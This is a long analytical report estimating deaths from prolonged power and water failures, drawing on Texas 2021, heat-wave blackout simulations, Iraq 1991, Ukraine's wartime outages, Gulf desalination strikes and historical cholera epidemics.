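All the numbers except the emPOWER count are round estimates. The total counts some people twice, such as dialysis patients who use insulin, and assumes that everyone in each group dies. It is more realistic to assume that nearly all the dialysis patients and people with type 1 diabetes die, along with perhaps a quarter of those in the emPOWER count. That would be about 3.7 million deaths, or 1.1 per cent of the population.

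The table leaves out people who fall ill later. American intensive care units admit around five million patients a year, and if they all died too, the total would still be under 6 per cent. The table also leaves out people who depend on other medicines, such as transplant recipients. In Sudan, 13 per cent of transplant recipients died, according to Zulfu.

Dialysis patients and people with type 1 diabetes alone make up 0.75 per cent of Americans, more than twice the 0.3 per cent yearly toll extrapolated from Spain's ten-hour blackout. Their deaths would also come early. About 250,000 Americans die in an ordinary month, and losing most dialysis patients in the first month would roughly triple that month's deaths. Worldwide, the two groups number about 13 million people, so a complete and lasting global collapse could kill millions before anyone starved.

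But if such a collapse killed 30 per cent of Americans, all the patients counted here would make up less than a fifth of the deaths, and probably closer to a thirtieth. Most of the dead would be people who needed none of this care when the power failed.

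## Heat and cold: death records and simulations

Many people who need no medical equipment still rely on electricity to keep their homes at a safe temperature, so a long blackout in very hot or very cold weather can kill people who were in no danger when it began.

### How heat and cold kill

The body cools itself by sweating and sending more blood to the skin, which makes the heart work harder. The strain grows as a heatwave gets hotter or longer, according to *Mortality risk associated with heatwave exposure*, and the added risk of death can last two or three days after the weather cools. Some victims die of heatstroke, in which the body overheats until organs fail. Many others die of heart attacks or strokes that a cooler room would have prevented.

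Cool nights let the body recover, but people who rely on air conditioning lose them in a blackout. Eric Klinenberg, a sociologist who wrote a book about Chicago's 1995 heat wave, said the body starts to break down after about 36 to 48 hours (Kommenda, Osaka and Ducroquet, *The disaster no major U.S. city is prepared for*).

In the cold, blood vessels in the skin narrow to save heat. This raises blood pressure and makes heart attacks and strokes more likely, even in people without hypothermia, which begins when the body's core temperature falls below 35°C. As core temperature falls further, the person becomes confused and stops shivering, and eventually the heart can stop. A frail person can develop hypothermia in a room well above freezing.

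Old people are most at risk from both heat and cold. They sweat and shiver less, and KFF Health News' *Postcard From Houston* reports that some illnesses and medicines also make it harder to regulate body temperature. People who live alone or cannot walk may be unable to reach a safer place.

How hot a home gets without power also depends on the building. *The emerging danger of post-hurricane heat waves* (Masters, 2026) explains that a century ago, many houses in the American South let breezes blow through from front to back, whereas newer ones may have large windows that do not open. According to Kommenda and colleagues, when it is 37°C outside, a shaded and well-insulated house without power might stay at about 27°C, while an uninsulated one in full sun gets about as hot as the street.

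Most modern heating also stops in a blackout. A gas boiler needs electricity for its pump and controls. District heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings, needs much larger pumps. The flats it serves often have no chimney or stove. Pipes can burst if the water in them freezes, and then the heating stays off after the power returns.

### Texas, February 2021

A winter storm in February 2021 overwhelmed the main Texas power grid. In a University of Houston survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021), almost 70 per cent of people served by that grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half lost water.

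The state eventually counted 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) gives the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Extreme cold, mainly hypothermia | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for instance by loss of dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

Most of the people who died of hypothermia were 60 or older.

Statistical estimates are about three times as high. BuzzFeed News (2021) predicted weekly deaths from the 2015 to 2019 records, subtracted deaths from COVID-19, and found 702 more deaths than expected in the week ending 20 February (interval 426 to 978). Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, which suggests that many of the uncounted deaths were recorded as ordinary heart attacks and strokes. The statistician Ariel Karlinsky later put the toll at 814, a number he called "very, very preliminary",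 according to KUT (2022). Karlinsky had advised BuzzFeed on its analysis, so the two estimates are not independent.

If the main grid serves about 26 million people, the 702 deaths in Texas amount to about 22 per million people per day without power. The rates for Spain in 2025 and New York in 2003 were about 9, and even the low end of the Texas interval gives about 14. Some of the 702 would have died without a blackout, though, because cold weather raises deaths even when the power stays on, partly through crashes on icy roads.

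The carbon monoxide deaths came from attempts to replace the missing heat and power. Burning fuel with too little air produces this gas, which has no smell and stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen. The usual sources are a generator running indoors, a charcoal grill used as a heater, or a car running in a closed garage. *Mortality surveillance during Winter Storm Uri, United States, 2021* reports that more than 1,400 Texans were treated for carbon monoxide poisoning during the outages, so the 19 who died were a small minority of those poisoned. A larger share would probably have died if hospitals had closed. In a long collapse, generators would become less dangerous as their fuel ran out, but charcoal and wood fires would not.

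A one-week count misses deaths that came later. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes. They compared the month before the storm with a four-week period that began about two weeks after it. Weekly mortality was falling, mainly because of COVID-19 vaccination, but it fell less in homes that had lost power or water. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week (interval 0.03 to 0.23), or roughly 40 extra deaths among the 8,521 residents of those homes. It was 0.60 points (0.04 to 1.16) in homes that had lost both, while homes that had lost only one showed no clear effect. Slower vaccination in the affected homes could produce the same pattern. But if the result is right, losing both services did far more harm than losing either one.

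### A simulated blackout in a heat wave

No large modern city has lost all its power for days in extreme heat. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated such a blackout in Phoenix, Atlanta and Detroit. They chose a severe five-day heat wave from each city's past and used a weather model to calculate outdoor temperatures for every square kilometre. A second model converted these into indoor temperatures for one-storey houses, two-storey houses and apartment blocks. They then assigned a simulated population to actual homes and estimated the temperature each person would experience each hour.

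In the blackout version, every home loses power for 48 hours and regains it during the next 72. Everyone stays home throughout and opens the windows whenever that would cool the room.

| City | Homes with central air conditioning | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths in blackout | Emergency visits in blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 94% | 2 | 6 | 12,540 |
| Detroit | 53% | 107 | 221 | no estimate |
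| Phoenix | 99% | 19 | 13,250 | 816,570 |

The Phoenix death figure is almost 1 per cent of the city's population, and the number of emergency visits is more than half of it. The paper gives the increase in Phoenix's death rate as about 700 per cent, but its rates, 1.3 and 917 per 100,000, differ by a factor of about 700.

Phoenix was by far the hottest of the three cities, with temperatures up to 45°C, and the blackout raised the average temperature people experienced by 6.4 degrees, compared with 2.2 in Atlanta. These differences explain only part of the gap, and most of the rest comes from how the researchers estimated deaths from indoor heat.

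Studies of heat deaths nearly always use outdoor temperature, often measured at an airport, so Stone and colleagues had to work out the outdoor temperature that would normally accompany the indoor heat of the blackout. In a city where almost everyone has air conditioning, indoor temperature barely changes when it gets hotter outside. A few extra degrees indoors therefore convert to an enormous increase in the equivalent outdoor temperature.

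The paper's results for reflective roofs show how steep this conversion is. The roofs lowered the average temperature people experienced in Phoenix by 1.3 degrees and cut predicted deaths by 66 per cent. On the outdoor curve the researchers used for Phoenix, 1.3 degrees changes the risk of death by only about 7 per cent. Phoenix would normally have roughly 140 deaths in five days, so the simulation implies nearly a hundred times the usual number. To get that from the outdoor curve, the temperature would have to rise by more than 80 degrees, far outside anything in the records the curve is based on.

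*Cost-benefit analysis of interventions to protect care home residents in England* used a much simpler rule, treating one degree indoors as equivalent to one degree outdoors. By that rule, 6.4 extra degrees would raise deaths in Phoenix by about 40 per cent, or fewer than 60 extra deaths. This much smaller estimate is surely too low, because the outdoor curve for Phoenix is based on people who spent most of each hot day in air conditioning. Ibbetson, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Exposure–Mortality Relationships for Indoor Heat*, have since developed a mathematical way to derive the indoor curve from the outdoor one. Their method is also a model, and the Phoenix figure most needs to be checked against deaths in real homes without cooling.

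The climate scientist Andrew Dessler estimated 1,200 to 2,800 deaths in Phoenix without using the conversion. In *How many people did the Beryl blackout kill?* (2024), he assumed that people who lose their air conditioning become as vulnerable as people in a city less adapted to heat. His method also extrapolates, since cooler cities do not get Phoenix's temperatures, but a toll in the low thousands is easier to defend than 13,250.

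In Stone and colleagues' simulation, 0.9 per cent of Phoenix's population dies in five days. As a rough check on that figure, they pointed to the area's homeless population. Heat killed 130 of about 8,200 homeless people there in 2021, or 1.6 per cent, but the researchers acknowledged that those deaths came over a whole warm season.

The simulation also assumes that everyone stays home. This overstates the deaths in a blackout confined to Phoenix, because many people would drive somewhere cooler, but it would be more realistic if the whole country had lost power and fuel. Its death rates come from times when hospitals were working. Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds, so most of the people in those 816,570 visits would get no treatment, and more of them would die.

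Houston fares much better than Phoenix in a similar model. Kommenda and colleagues adapted the method for the Houston area and estimated that a severe five-day heat wave would kill 600 to 1,500 people during a blackout, compared with about 50 if the power stayed on. The higher estimate is about 0.02 per cent of the area's population of more than seven million.

### Observed outages in hot weather

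Hurricane Beryl cut power to 2.7 million customers in and around Houston in July 2024, and 226,000 of them still had no power eight days later. Officials attributed 14 deaths to heat. Masters lists three other American hurricanes since 2017 in which heat killed people after the power failed, with official counts of 9 to 14 deaths each. These counts are probably too low, for the same reason as in Texas. Dessler estimated 63 or 361 deaths for Beryl, depending on whether he used Chicago or Seattle as the comparison, and concluded that the true number was probably around 100.

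The outage also changed who fell ill. KPRC's *After the hurricane* (2025) described a National Weather Service study that counted 437 visits for heat illness in the week after Beryl, nearly twice the usual rate. Most of the patients were aged 60 to 79, whereas the typical patient on an ordinary hot day in Houston is a man between 20 and 39.

*Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* examined whether losing power makes heat deadlier by comparing 46 districts that had outages after a 2019 typhoon with 90 that did not, all in the prefectures around Tokyo. In the first three days, ambulance trips for heat illness doubled in the affected districts, and deaths from all causes rose by 11 per cent (interval 2 to 22).

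The researchers then tested whether hot days became more dangerous as districts lost more of their electricity. Hot days clearly had a larger effect on ambulance trips, 2.3 times the usual size when electricity use was down by 20 per cent. There was no sign of a change in their effect on deaths. A hot day normally raised deaths by 10 per cent, and the estimate with the same loss of electricity was 4 per cent, with an interval from 18 per cent fewer deaths to 33 per cent more. The extra deaths after the typhoon may therefore have had other causes, such as the storm itself or failed medical equipment.

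This result does not refute the Phoenix simulation. The hot days in the Japanese comparison averaged 30°C, cooler than a typical night in the Phoenix heat wave. Where a district's electricity use fell by a fifth, most homes probably still had power, and ambulances were taking people who collapsed to hospitals that could treat them. The Tokyo result is good evidence that a partial outage in ordinary summer heat kills few people. Predicting deaths in a city with no cooling at 45°C still depends on models, and their estimates for Phoenix differ by a factor of five to ten.

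### Season, climate and self-protection

Spain's 2025 outage came in mild April weather, when a flat without heating or cooling is safe for almost everyone. A January collapse in Canada or Russia would be an emergency within hours, but after a May collapse people would have months to find stoves and cut wood. *Heat Waves in the United States*, which covered 43 American communities, found that the risk of death depended on a heat wave's intensity, length and timing in the season.

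A year-long collapse would include both a summer and a winter. Sixty days at the Texas rate would kill about 0.13 per cent of a population. The real figure could be higher in a colder country, or lower because the frailest people die first and the rest learn to cope. *Heat Waves in the United States* cites a study that found summer heat deaths depend partly on how many people died of influenza the previous winter, which is some evidence that the frailest die first.

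Deaths would be concentrated where the weather is dangerous and people rely on machines to heat or cool their homes. These places include the deserts of Arizona and the Persian Gulf in summer, and the cities of Russia, Canada and northern China in winter. Most households in India have no air conditioner, so a blackout would stop their fans but warm their homes much less than homes in Phoenix. A subsistence farmer who heats one room with wood would lose almost no heating.

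People can do more against cold than against heat. A family can add clothes and bedding, shut off most of the house and live in one room. Each resting adult there gives off roughly 100 watts of heat. Some Ukrainians have got through wartime winters without central heating. A wood stove with a chimney can keep a room safe for as long as there is enough wood. An open fire in a flat can cause carbon monoxide poisoning or burn down the building.

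Without power, the main defences against heat are shade, basements, wet skin and rest. Wet skin works poorly in humid air, and people who sweat heavily need a lot of drinking water when the water supply may also have failed. After Beryl, Houston residents filled bathtubs with ice, shared generators and packed into hotels that still had power. The ice and petrol they used also came from places with electricity. According to the University of Arizona, one family told a reporter they had spent more than $400 on petrol and slept in their truck because it was the only place with cool air.

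Moving away is the best protection if somewhere safer is within reach. Residents with money and flexible jobs left Houston for nearby towns, while many people who were poor, disabled or unable to leave work stayed behind. In a nationwide blackout, people leaving Phoenix in July could still find cooler air in the mountains of northern Arizona, but they would have to get there before running out of fuel and would need food and clean water when they arrived.

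## Surveys and counts after wartime attacks on power and water

The closest evidence on deliberate collapse comes from war, because attackers who wreck a power or water system often want it to stay wrecked. In 1991, Iraq lost almost all its electricity at once. Ukraine has repeatedly lost large parts of its supply since October 2022, and in 2026 missiles have struck plants in the Gulf that make drinking water.

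### Iraq without power, 1991

The United Nations (UN) imposed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition bombed the country for 43 days from January 1991. Iraq then had about 18 million people. Most lived in towns, most homes had electricity, and about 70 per cent of the food was imported. Zaidi's *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance* (1994) put electricity output after the war at under 300 megawatts, or about 4 per cent of pre-war capacity. By late August, about six months after the war, output had recovered to almost 3,500 megawatts, or 37 per cent of capacity. But Iraq had built far more capacity than it used, and the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) estimated that the restored supply equalled 68 per cent of peak demand in 1990.

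The water supply failed along with the electricity. Before the war, Baghdad had received about 450 litres per person a day. Supply fell below 10 litres, then recovered by mid-March to 30 or 40 litres in about 70 per cent of the city, according to the UN mission's findings, excerpted in MERIP's *Report of the UN Mission to Assess Humanitarian Needs in Iraq* (1991). Raw sewage ran into the Tigris, the city's source of drinking water. Officials told people to boil their water, but few had the fuel to do so.

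A second mission went in the summer. The United Nations' *Report to the Secretary-General dated 15 July 1991 on humanitarian needs* (1991) estimated that 2.5 million people had lost piped water altogether and the other 14.5 million who relied on the system got a quarter of the pre-war amount. Diarrhoeal disease was four times as common as a year earlier. The International Study Team, a group of 87 researchers, tested drinking water from 158 homes around the country and found gross bacterial contamination in 106 samples.

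Experts predicted mass deaths from these conditions. The March mission warned of epidemic and famine, and the July mission warned of "massive starvation throughout the country" unless help came in time. A Harvard medical team forecast about 170,000 deaths among children under five, according to Green Left's *Harvard team visits Iraq* (1991). The International Study Team thought water services could fall to 5 to 10 per cent of capacity within months.

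The worst of these forecasts did not come true. Zaidi returned in November 1993 and found that most households had electricity, with daily cuts, and that the water system in Basra, the main southern city, was running at half its pre-war capacity. There had been outbreaks of cholera and typhoid, and doctors were treating children for severe malnutrition, which had been rare before the war. But there was no mass starvation. The government's food ration reached nearly everyone in the areas it controlled and covered between a third and a half of what people needed, and families sold furniture and jewellery to buy the rest.

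### Counting Iraq's dead

The first national estimate of deaths came from the International Study Team's household survey. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio, Chase and colleagues, 1992) reports the results. Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households and asked women aged 15 to 49 for the birth and death dates of every child born since the start of 1985. The survey covered 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died. After the war began, children under five died at 3.2 times the earlier rate (interval 2.8 to 3.7), which implied about 46,900 excess deaths between January and August 1991.

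Much of the rise was in diseases spread by dirty water. Zaidi, who worked on the survey, reports that deaths from diarrhoea increased from 2.1 to 11.9 per 1,000 children a year. Iraq had about 3.3 million children under five, so over eight months that is about 21,500 extra deaths, nearly half of the total excess. Deaths from injury also quadrupled, but from a much lower level.

Child mortality rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, but only 1.9-fold in central Iraq and 1.7-fold in Baghdad, although the whole country had lost its electricity. The north and south had also risen against the government in March, and the army crushed both revolts while huge numbers of people fled. Some of the children who died of diarrhoea died in refugee camps, not in cities with broken waterworks. If child mortality had risen everywhere by only as much as in Baghdad and the centre, there would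 have been roughly 15,000 to 19,000 excess child deaths. That range is a better guide than 46,900 to the combined effect of sanctions and the loss of power and water, though it may be too low for the south, where clean water took longer to return.

The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte then estimated deaths at all ages in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (1993). She compared the survey's figure for infant mortality after the war, 93 deaths per 1,000 births, with a rate of 37 projected from earlier surveys. Using model life tables, which are standard tables for inferring death rates at every age when only some are known, she estimated that 111,000 people died in 1991 from the health effects of the war, 70,000 of them under 15. Bombing and other direct effects killed about 3,500 civilians.

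An extra 111,000 deaths would have doubled Iraq's normal annual total and amounted to 0.6 per cent of the population. But about 41,000 of those deaths are of people aged 15 or over, and the survey asked only about children. The adult figure depends on the assumption that when infant deaths rise after a war, adult deaths rise with them in the pattern seen in ordinary populations. Daponte acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong.

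She also cited a lower estimate of 70,000 from the US Census Bureau. The Bureau assumed a rise in infant mortality only a quarter as large as hers, from 67 to 81, yet its total is, oddly, more than half of hers. Her main conclusion is more certain than either total, because even 15,000 indirect deaths would be more than four times the number of civilians killed directly.

Later surveys cast doubt on the starting figures. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares three large household surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, in which women gave full histories of their children's births and deaths. All three show only a slight rise in child mortality in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the 1991 survey had probably understated child deaths before the war and overstated them afterwards. Daponte had already found one fault in the 1991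 survey. The team had discarded 96 records with missing information, and 35 of those children had died, so the exclusion removed 0.6 per cent of births but 4.4 per cent of deaths.

By the 1991 survey's figures, each extra ten deaths per 1,000 births meant about 5,500 more dead children over the eight months, so a slight rise would mean thousands of deaths, not tens of thousands. The later surveys also have a weakness, since they asked women to recall events from 13 to 20 years earlier, and older women tend to leave out children who died. The organisers of the 2004 survey thought so many deaths were missing that they went back to every household. Excess child deaths in 1991 probably numbered between several thousand and 46,900, and the surveys cannot narrow that range further.

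### How Iraq's numbers went wrong

Sanctions continued after the war, and researchers kept trying to count the deaths. In 1995 Iraqi government staff carried out a small survey in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Based on the results, researchers suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers returned with foreign supervisors in 1996 and 1997, many mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded under their names. Some of the supposed child deaths had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

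Unicef, the UN's children's agency, ran a much larger survey in 1999. In the centre and south, which Saddam Hussein's government controlled, it covered 24,000 households, and the government again supplied the interviewers. The results showed deaths under five rising from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. A panel of independent experts checked the survey and found nothing wrong. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

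The three later surveys put the rate in the late 1990s at about 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that someone had rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the answers, because the government wanted the sanctions lifted. The UN corrected its own figures, raising its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in the early 2000s from 57 to 70 years.

The 1999 survey was large, carefully designed and backed by a respected agency, but it still collected false answers. A confidence interval does not account for false answers, because it allows only for chance. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths for 1991 to 1998, "with 95% certainty", and another of at most 68,000 for 1991 to 1996. The two extra years in the first estimate are far from enough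 to explain the gap.

Unicef's estimate of 500,000 deaths would have had another problem even with honest data. It assumed that an earlier decline in death rates would have continued, which might not have happened anyway. Deciding what would have happened without an event is hardest when several disasters overlap. Zaidi thought it was impossible by August 1991 to separate the effects of the war, the revolts and the sanctions. Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, suggested that statisticians should perhaps just estimate death rates for each period and leave political scientists to argue over the blame.

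### Ukraine since October 2022

Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply in the autumn of 2022. An attack on 15 November cut off about 10 million consumers, and another on 23 November brought down the national grid, according to DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. Power returned to most of the country within days. DiXi Group counts four such campaigns up to early 2026, mostly in autumn and winter, when people use the most electricity. Russia used about 2,800 missiles and drones in these attacks from 2022 to 2024, and about 12,800 from the start of 2025 to early 2026. Russian cyberattacks on the grid have had far smaller effects.

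Last winter was Ukraine's worst so far. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish government-funded research institute OSW, estimates that attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had when the season began. Some outages lasted more than 24 hours. About 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment buildings lost heating several times for days on end, affecting around two million people. When heating failed on 9 January, it was −17 to −20°C outside, according to Ukraine Health Cluster (2026), a group of aid agencies. Many apartments cooled to 12°C. The loss of one large heating plant in February left about 1,100 buildings permanently without heat.

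In 2023 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russia's attacks on energy infrastructure were disproportionate and amounted to war crimes, and said they might also be crimes against humanity. The commission based its finding partly on the harm to civilians who lost heat, water and medical care in winter, but did not estimate how many people died as a result.

Nobody else has produced a reliable figure either. Kyiv's city administration said in March that it had no record of any death linked to the outages, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026), but this is weak evidence of the true toll. Officials had examined the deaths of two residents in their eighties that people blamed on the cold, and attributed both to chronic heart disease. A doctor told the newspaper that the risk of death peaks five or six days after severe cold and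 can last for about three weeks.

Al Jazeera's *In Ukraine, deaths from hypothermia rise as Russia attacks energy system* (2026) reported at least 10 deaths from hypothermia in two western regions, and at least 18 people killed by carbon monoxide from wood and coal fires. It extrapolated from the 10 deaths to "close to 200" nationwide. The same rate gives only about 140, because the two regions had 2.1 million people before the war and about 30 million now live in government-controlled Ukraine. Neither figure measures deaths from the outages, because both include some people, many of them homeless, who would die of hypothermia in any hard winter, and both leave out deaths from heart attacks and strokes caused by the cold.

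The Texas blackout of 2021 gives another rough comparison. If two million people in Kyiv spent a total of ten days without heat and died at the Texas rate of 22 per million per day, the toll would be about 440. That is perhaps 5 per cent of the deaths expected in the city in a normal winter. Complete death records could show an excess of that size, but so many people have moved or fled that the expected number of deaths is uncertain.

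### Why Ukraine has not had mass deaths

Hundreds or even a few thousand indirect deaths would be a tiny share of 30 million people. One reason the share would be so small is that Ukraine lost only part of its power. Even after the worst attacks it could supply some electricity, which it rationed by cutting off districts in turn. Crews could usually repair drone damage within about half a day, according to OSW. Repairing power plants takes far longer. For the coming winter, the government planned to repair or rebuild 4 of the 9 gigawatts and to add 1.5 gigawatts of small new plants.

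Neighbouring countries made up much of the shortfall. Imports supplied about 20 per cent of Ukraine's electricity in the winter months. Ukraine also imported nearly all its petrol and diesel, and OSW attributes a sharp rise in fuel imports last winter mainly to generators. Foreign grants and loans paid for 70 per cent of the gas that the state company Naftogaz bought abroad in 2025. Gas still reached many kitchens, and one person quoted in Amnesty International's *Mine is half-trouble only... I can ignite the gas, heat a brick* (2026) kept warm by heating a brick on the stove.

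This help depended on politics as well as on power lines and roads. During a dispute over Russian oil, Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop selling electricity to Ukraine, but neither did. In February the two countries supplied about 68 per cent of Ukraine's electricity imports, or roughly a seventh of all the electricity it used.

People could also leave. Kyiv's mayor said on 22 January that 600,000 of the city's three million residents had already gone, many of them to relatives' country houses heated by wood or coal. UN News (2025) described aid groups setting up heated tents where those who stayed could eat, warm up and charge their phones. Shops stayed stocked, so residents seldom lacked food last winter, even though they lacked electricity and heat.

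Food may be less secure this winter. *'Kyiv is not ready for this'* (Doluda, 2026) reported in November that Russia had begun hitting food warehouses and supermarket distribution centres, and that some foods were disappearing from Kyiv's shelves. The year's largest attack on the energy system came on 3 November. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) gives the energy ministry's count of more than 1,000 strikes since September, with hourly power cuts in most regions. OSW had warned in April that another winter as severe as the last could bring Ukraine to the brink of a "severe systemic crisis". Empty shelves in a few shops would not mean hunger, but they would be the first sign that the food supply, one of Ukraine's main protections, was failing.

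### Drinking water in the Gulf

Kuwait has no river to supply it and gets about 90 per cent of its drinking water from desalination plants, which remove salt from seawater. The commonly quoted share is about 86 per cent for Oman, 70 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 42 per cent for the United Arab Emirates. Qatar and Bahrain depend on desalination about as heavily as Kuwait.

These plants came under fire in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Gambrell and Ezzidin (2026), in *Desalination plants, a vital source of Mideast drinking water, come under attack*, reported that Iran struck Kuwaiti desalination plants twice in two days in July. The second strike started a fire and forced several power units offline. Iranian state television said that American strikes had also hit an electricity and desalination plant in southern Iran, where the energy ministry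 was asking people in extreme heat to use less power. Gambrell and Ezzidin reported several injuries in Kuwait but no deaths from lack of water. They wrote on the day of the second strike, too soon to know how long the damage would last.

A complete and lasting loss of desalination would be more dangerous than Baghdad's water crisis in 1991. The Tigris was filthy, but people who drank from it did not die of thirst. In a Kuwaiti summer, someone with nothing to drink would die within days. Stored water and rationing are the main protection. Baghdad supplied 450 litres per person a day before the war, and many residents got 30 in March 1991. A reserve that lasts one week at 450 litres would last 15 weeks at 30, provided that the water could still reach people.

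Kuwait lost its desalination plants during the Iraqi occupation of August 1990 to February 1991. A UN mission in March 1991 found power stations and desalination plants beyond repair, but it expected basic services to return to the capital by mid-April and to other areas within six months, according to MERIP. Food, water and petrol were already arriving, and the mission saw little immediate need for traditional humanitarian aid. Recovery was easier because much of the population had fled, Kuwait could pay for whatever it needed, and its allies were willing to bring it in.

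### Repair and open borders

Iraq and Kuwait came out of the same war in the same month with their power systems in ruins. The UN missions that visited them expected Kuwait to recover quickly and Iraq to face a catastrophe. Kuwait could buy equipment from anywhere, while Iraq could not sell its oil, and sanctions delayed or blocked many of the goods it needed.

| Case | What failed | Repair | Supplies from outside |
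|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 96% of electricity capacity | Mostly with salvaged parts | Severely restricted |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Power and desalination | With imported equipment | Open, with allied help |
| Ukraine, winter 2025–26 | More than half of generating capacity | Continuous, between attacks | Open, with foreign funding |
| Kuwait, July 2026 | Parts of the power and water supply | Too early to judge | Shipping disrupted by war |

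Borders and spare parts do not explain all of the difference in deaths between Iraq and Ukraine. Iraq had more young children, who are the most likely to die of diarrhoea. It also lost far more of its electricity, and its army was putting down two revolts. Ukraine's elderly population faces greater danger from cold.

Although Iraq's borders were closed, engineers raised power output from 4 to 37 per cent of capacity in about six months by taking parts from wrecked equipment and running the surviving plants without normal maintenance. But the United Nations warned in July 1991 that this method had nearly reached its limit, and that output would decline without major imports of new parts. At most of the water plants the International Study Team inspected, shortages of spare parts and chlorine limited operation more than war damage did.

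Iraq still received some food and medicine from abroad, and its factories' foreign suppliers were still in business. Ukraine has survived on Polish and Lithuanian fuel, Hungarian electricity and European money. A blackout across Europe would have stopped most of that help, even with open borders.

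## Outbreak records after water treatment fails

Diarrhoea accounted for nearly half of the excess child deaths in the 1991 survey of Iraq. Outbreaks elsewhere show how a failed water system causes such deaths and why their number varies so much from place to place.

When the pumps stop, people fetch water from rivers, ponds and shallow wells, and human waste from streets and yards drains into the same sources. Taps that still run may also be unsafe, because dirty groundwater can leak into pipes that have lost pressure. Cholera, typhoid or dysentery can then spread to everyone who shares the water if someone in the area already carries it, but dirty water alone will not start an epidemic of these diseases.

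### Hamburg and Altona, 1892

In 1892, Hamburg piped unfiltered water to homes from the Elbe above the city, where the river was fairly clean. The neighbouring city of Altona took its water below Hamburg, after the sewage of nearly 800,000 people had entered the river, but filtered it through beds of sand. *The Book World of Medicine and Science*, a magazine column from 1893, describes a street where the two supplies met. Cholera was rampant in the houses with Hamburg water, but there was not one case on the side with Altona water.

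Cholera made about 17,000 of Hamburg's roughly 620,000 people ill and killed about 8,600, or 1.4 per cent of the city. Families on opposite sides of a street on the border with Altona had much the same weather, air and neighbours, so water is by far the most likely explanation for the difference in cholera between them. Investigators traced a later outbreak in Altona to a sand filter that had frozen and stopped trapping bacteria.

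Hamburg's pumps kept working throughout the outbreak and carried cholera to households all over the city. In a blackout the pipes would run dry, and cholera would have to spread through rivers, wells and dirty hands, which might be slower.

Filtration also reduced typhoid. Albany, New York, drew its drinking water from the Hudson River, which carried sewage from Albany and other cities. According to *Water Filtration in America* (1901), typhoid killed an average of 85 people a year there before the city began filtering its water in August 1899, and 24 in the following eleven months. Albany had about 94,000 people, so typhoid killed fewer than one in 1,000 a year even before filtration.

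### How cholera kills, and how fluids prevent it

Cholera bacteria release a toxin that makes the gut pour out water and salt. A severely ill patient loses more than a tenth of their body weight in fluid, and the heart no longer has enough blood to pump. *Cholera epidemic in Yemen, 2016–18* (Camacho, Bouhenia and colleagues, 2018) notes that even a healthy person can die within hours of the first symptoms.

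The gut can still absorb water that contains the right amounts of sugar and salt, so most patients can recover by drinking a simple solution. The sickest first need fluid through a vein. A severely dehydrated adult needs about six litres in the first few hours and more for as long as the diarrhoea lasts. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients die with such care, compared with up to half without it.

The recorded case fatality of cholera was even higher before doctors knew how to replace fluids. *Historical Epidemiology of the Second Cholera Pandemic* gives figures of 39 to 73 per cent for eight European cities in 1832, and *A History of Epidemic Cholera in Berlin in the Year 1853* gives 60 to 67 per cent for seven Berlin epidemics between 1831 and 1852. Doctors at the time probably recorded mainly the worst cases, so these percentages exaggerate the danger to an average patient.

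Losing medical care can therefore raise the death toll fifty-fold even if no more people are infected. But the basic treatment needs no electricity, and Ahmed, Bardhan and colleagues (2011) point out in *The 2008 Cholera Epidemic in Zimbabwe* that it can prevent deaths even in a makeshift centre.

### Zimbabwe, Yemen and Khartoum

Zimbabwe's worst cholera epidemic began in August 2008, when the economy was failing, water and sewage systems had broken down, and many doctors and nurses had left. More than two-thirds of the deaths occurred in places without access to treatment. Ahmed and colleagues, cholera specialists from Bangladesh, examined 93 patients in January 2009 and found more than half severely dehydrated. Only about a third had drunk rehydration solution at home, and more than 60 per cent lived over five kilometres from the treatment centre. More than a third had been drinking tap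 water, and the tap water the team tested in Harare, the capital, contained bacteria and very little chlorine.

Harare had another large outbreak in 2018, in which 46 of 9,755 patients died, according to *A stitch in time*. That is a case fatality rate of 0.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent nationally ten years earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a clinic is easier to reach in a capital city than in a remote village.

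Yemen's cholera epidemic, the largest on record at the time, came during a war and a blockade. Damage to the water supply and the high price of fuel for pumping groundwater may have led people to take water from ponds and streams. At the peak in mid-2017, health workers reported more than 50,000 suspected cases in a week. More than half the country's health facilities were not fully functional, yet the reported case fatality rate was only 0.22 per cent. This may be partly because patients sought care quickly. Where clinics recorded the timing, 96 per cent of patients arrived within two days of falling ill.

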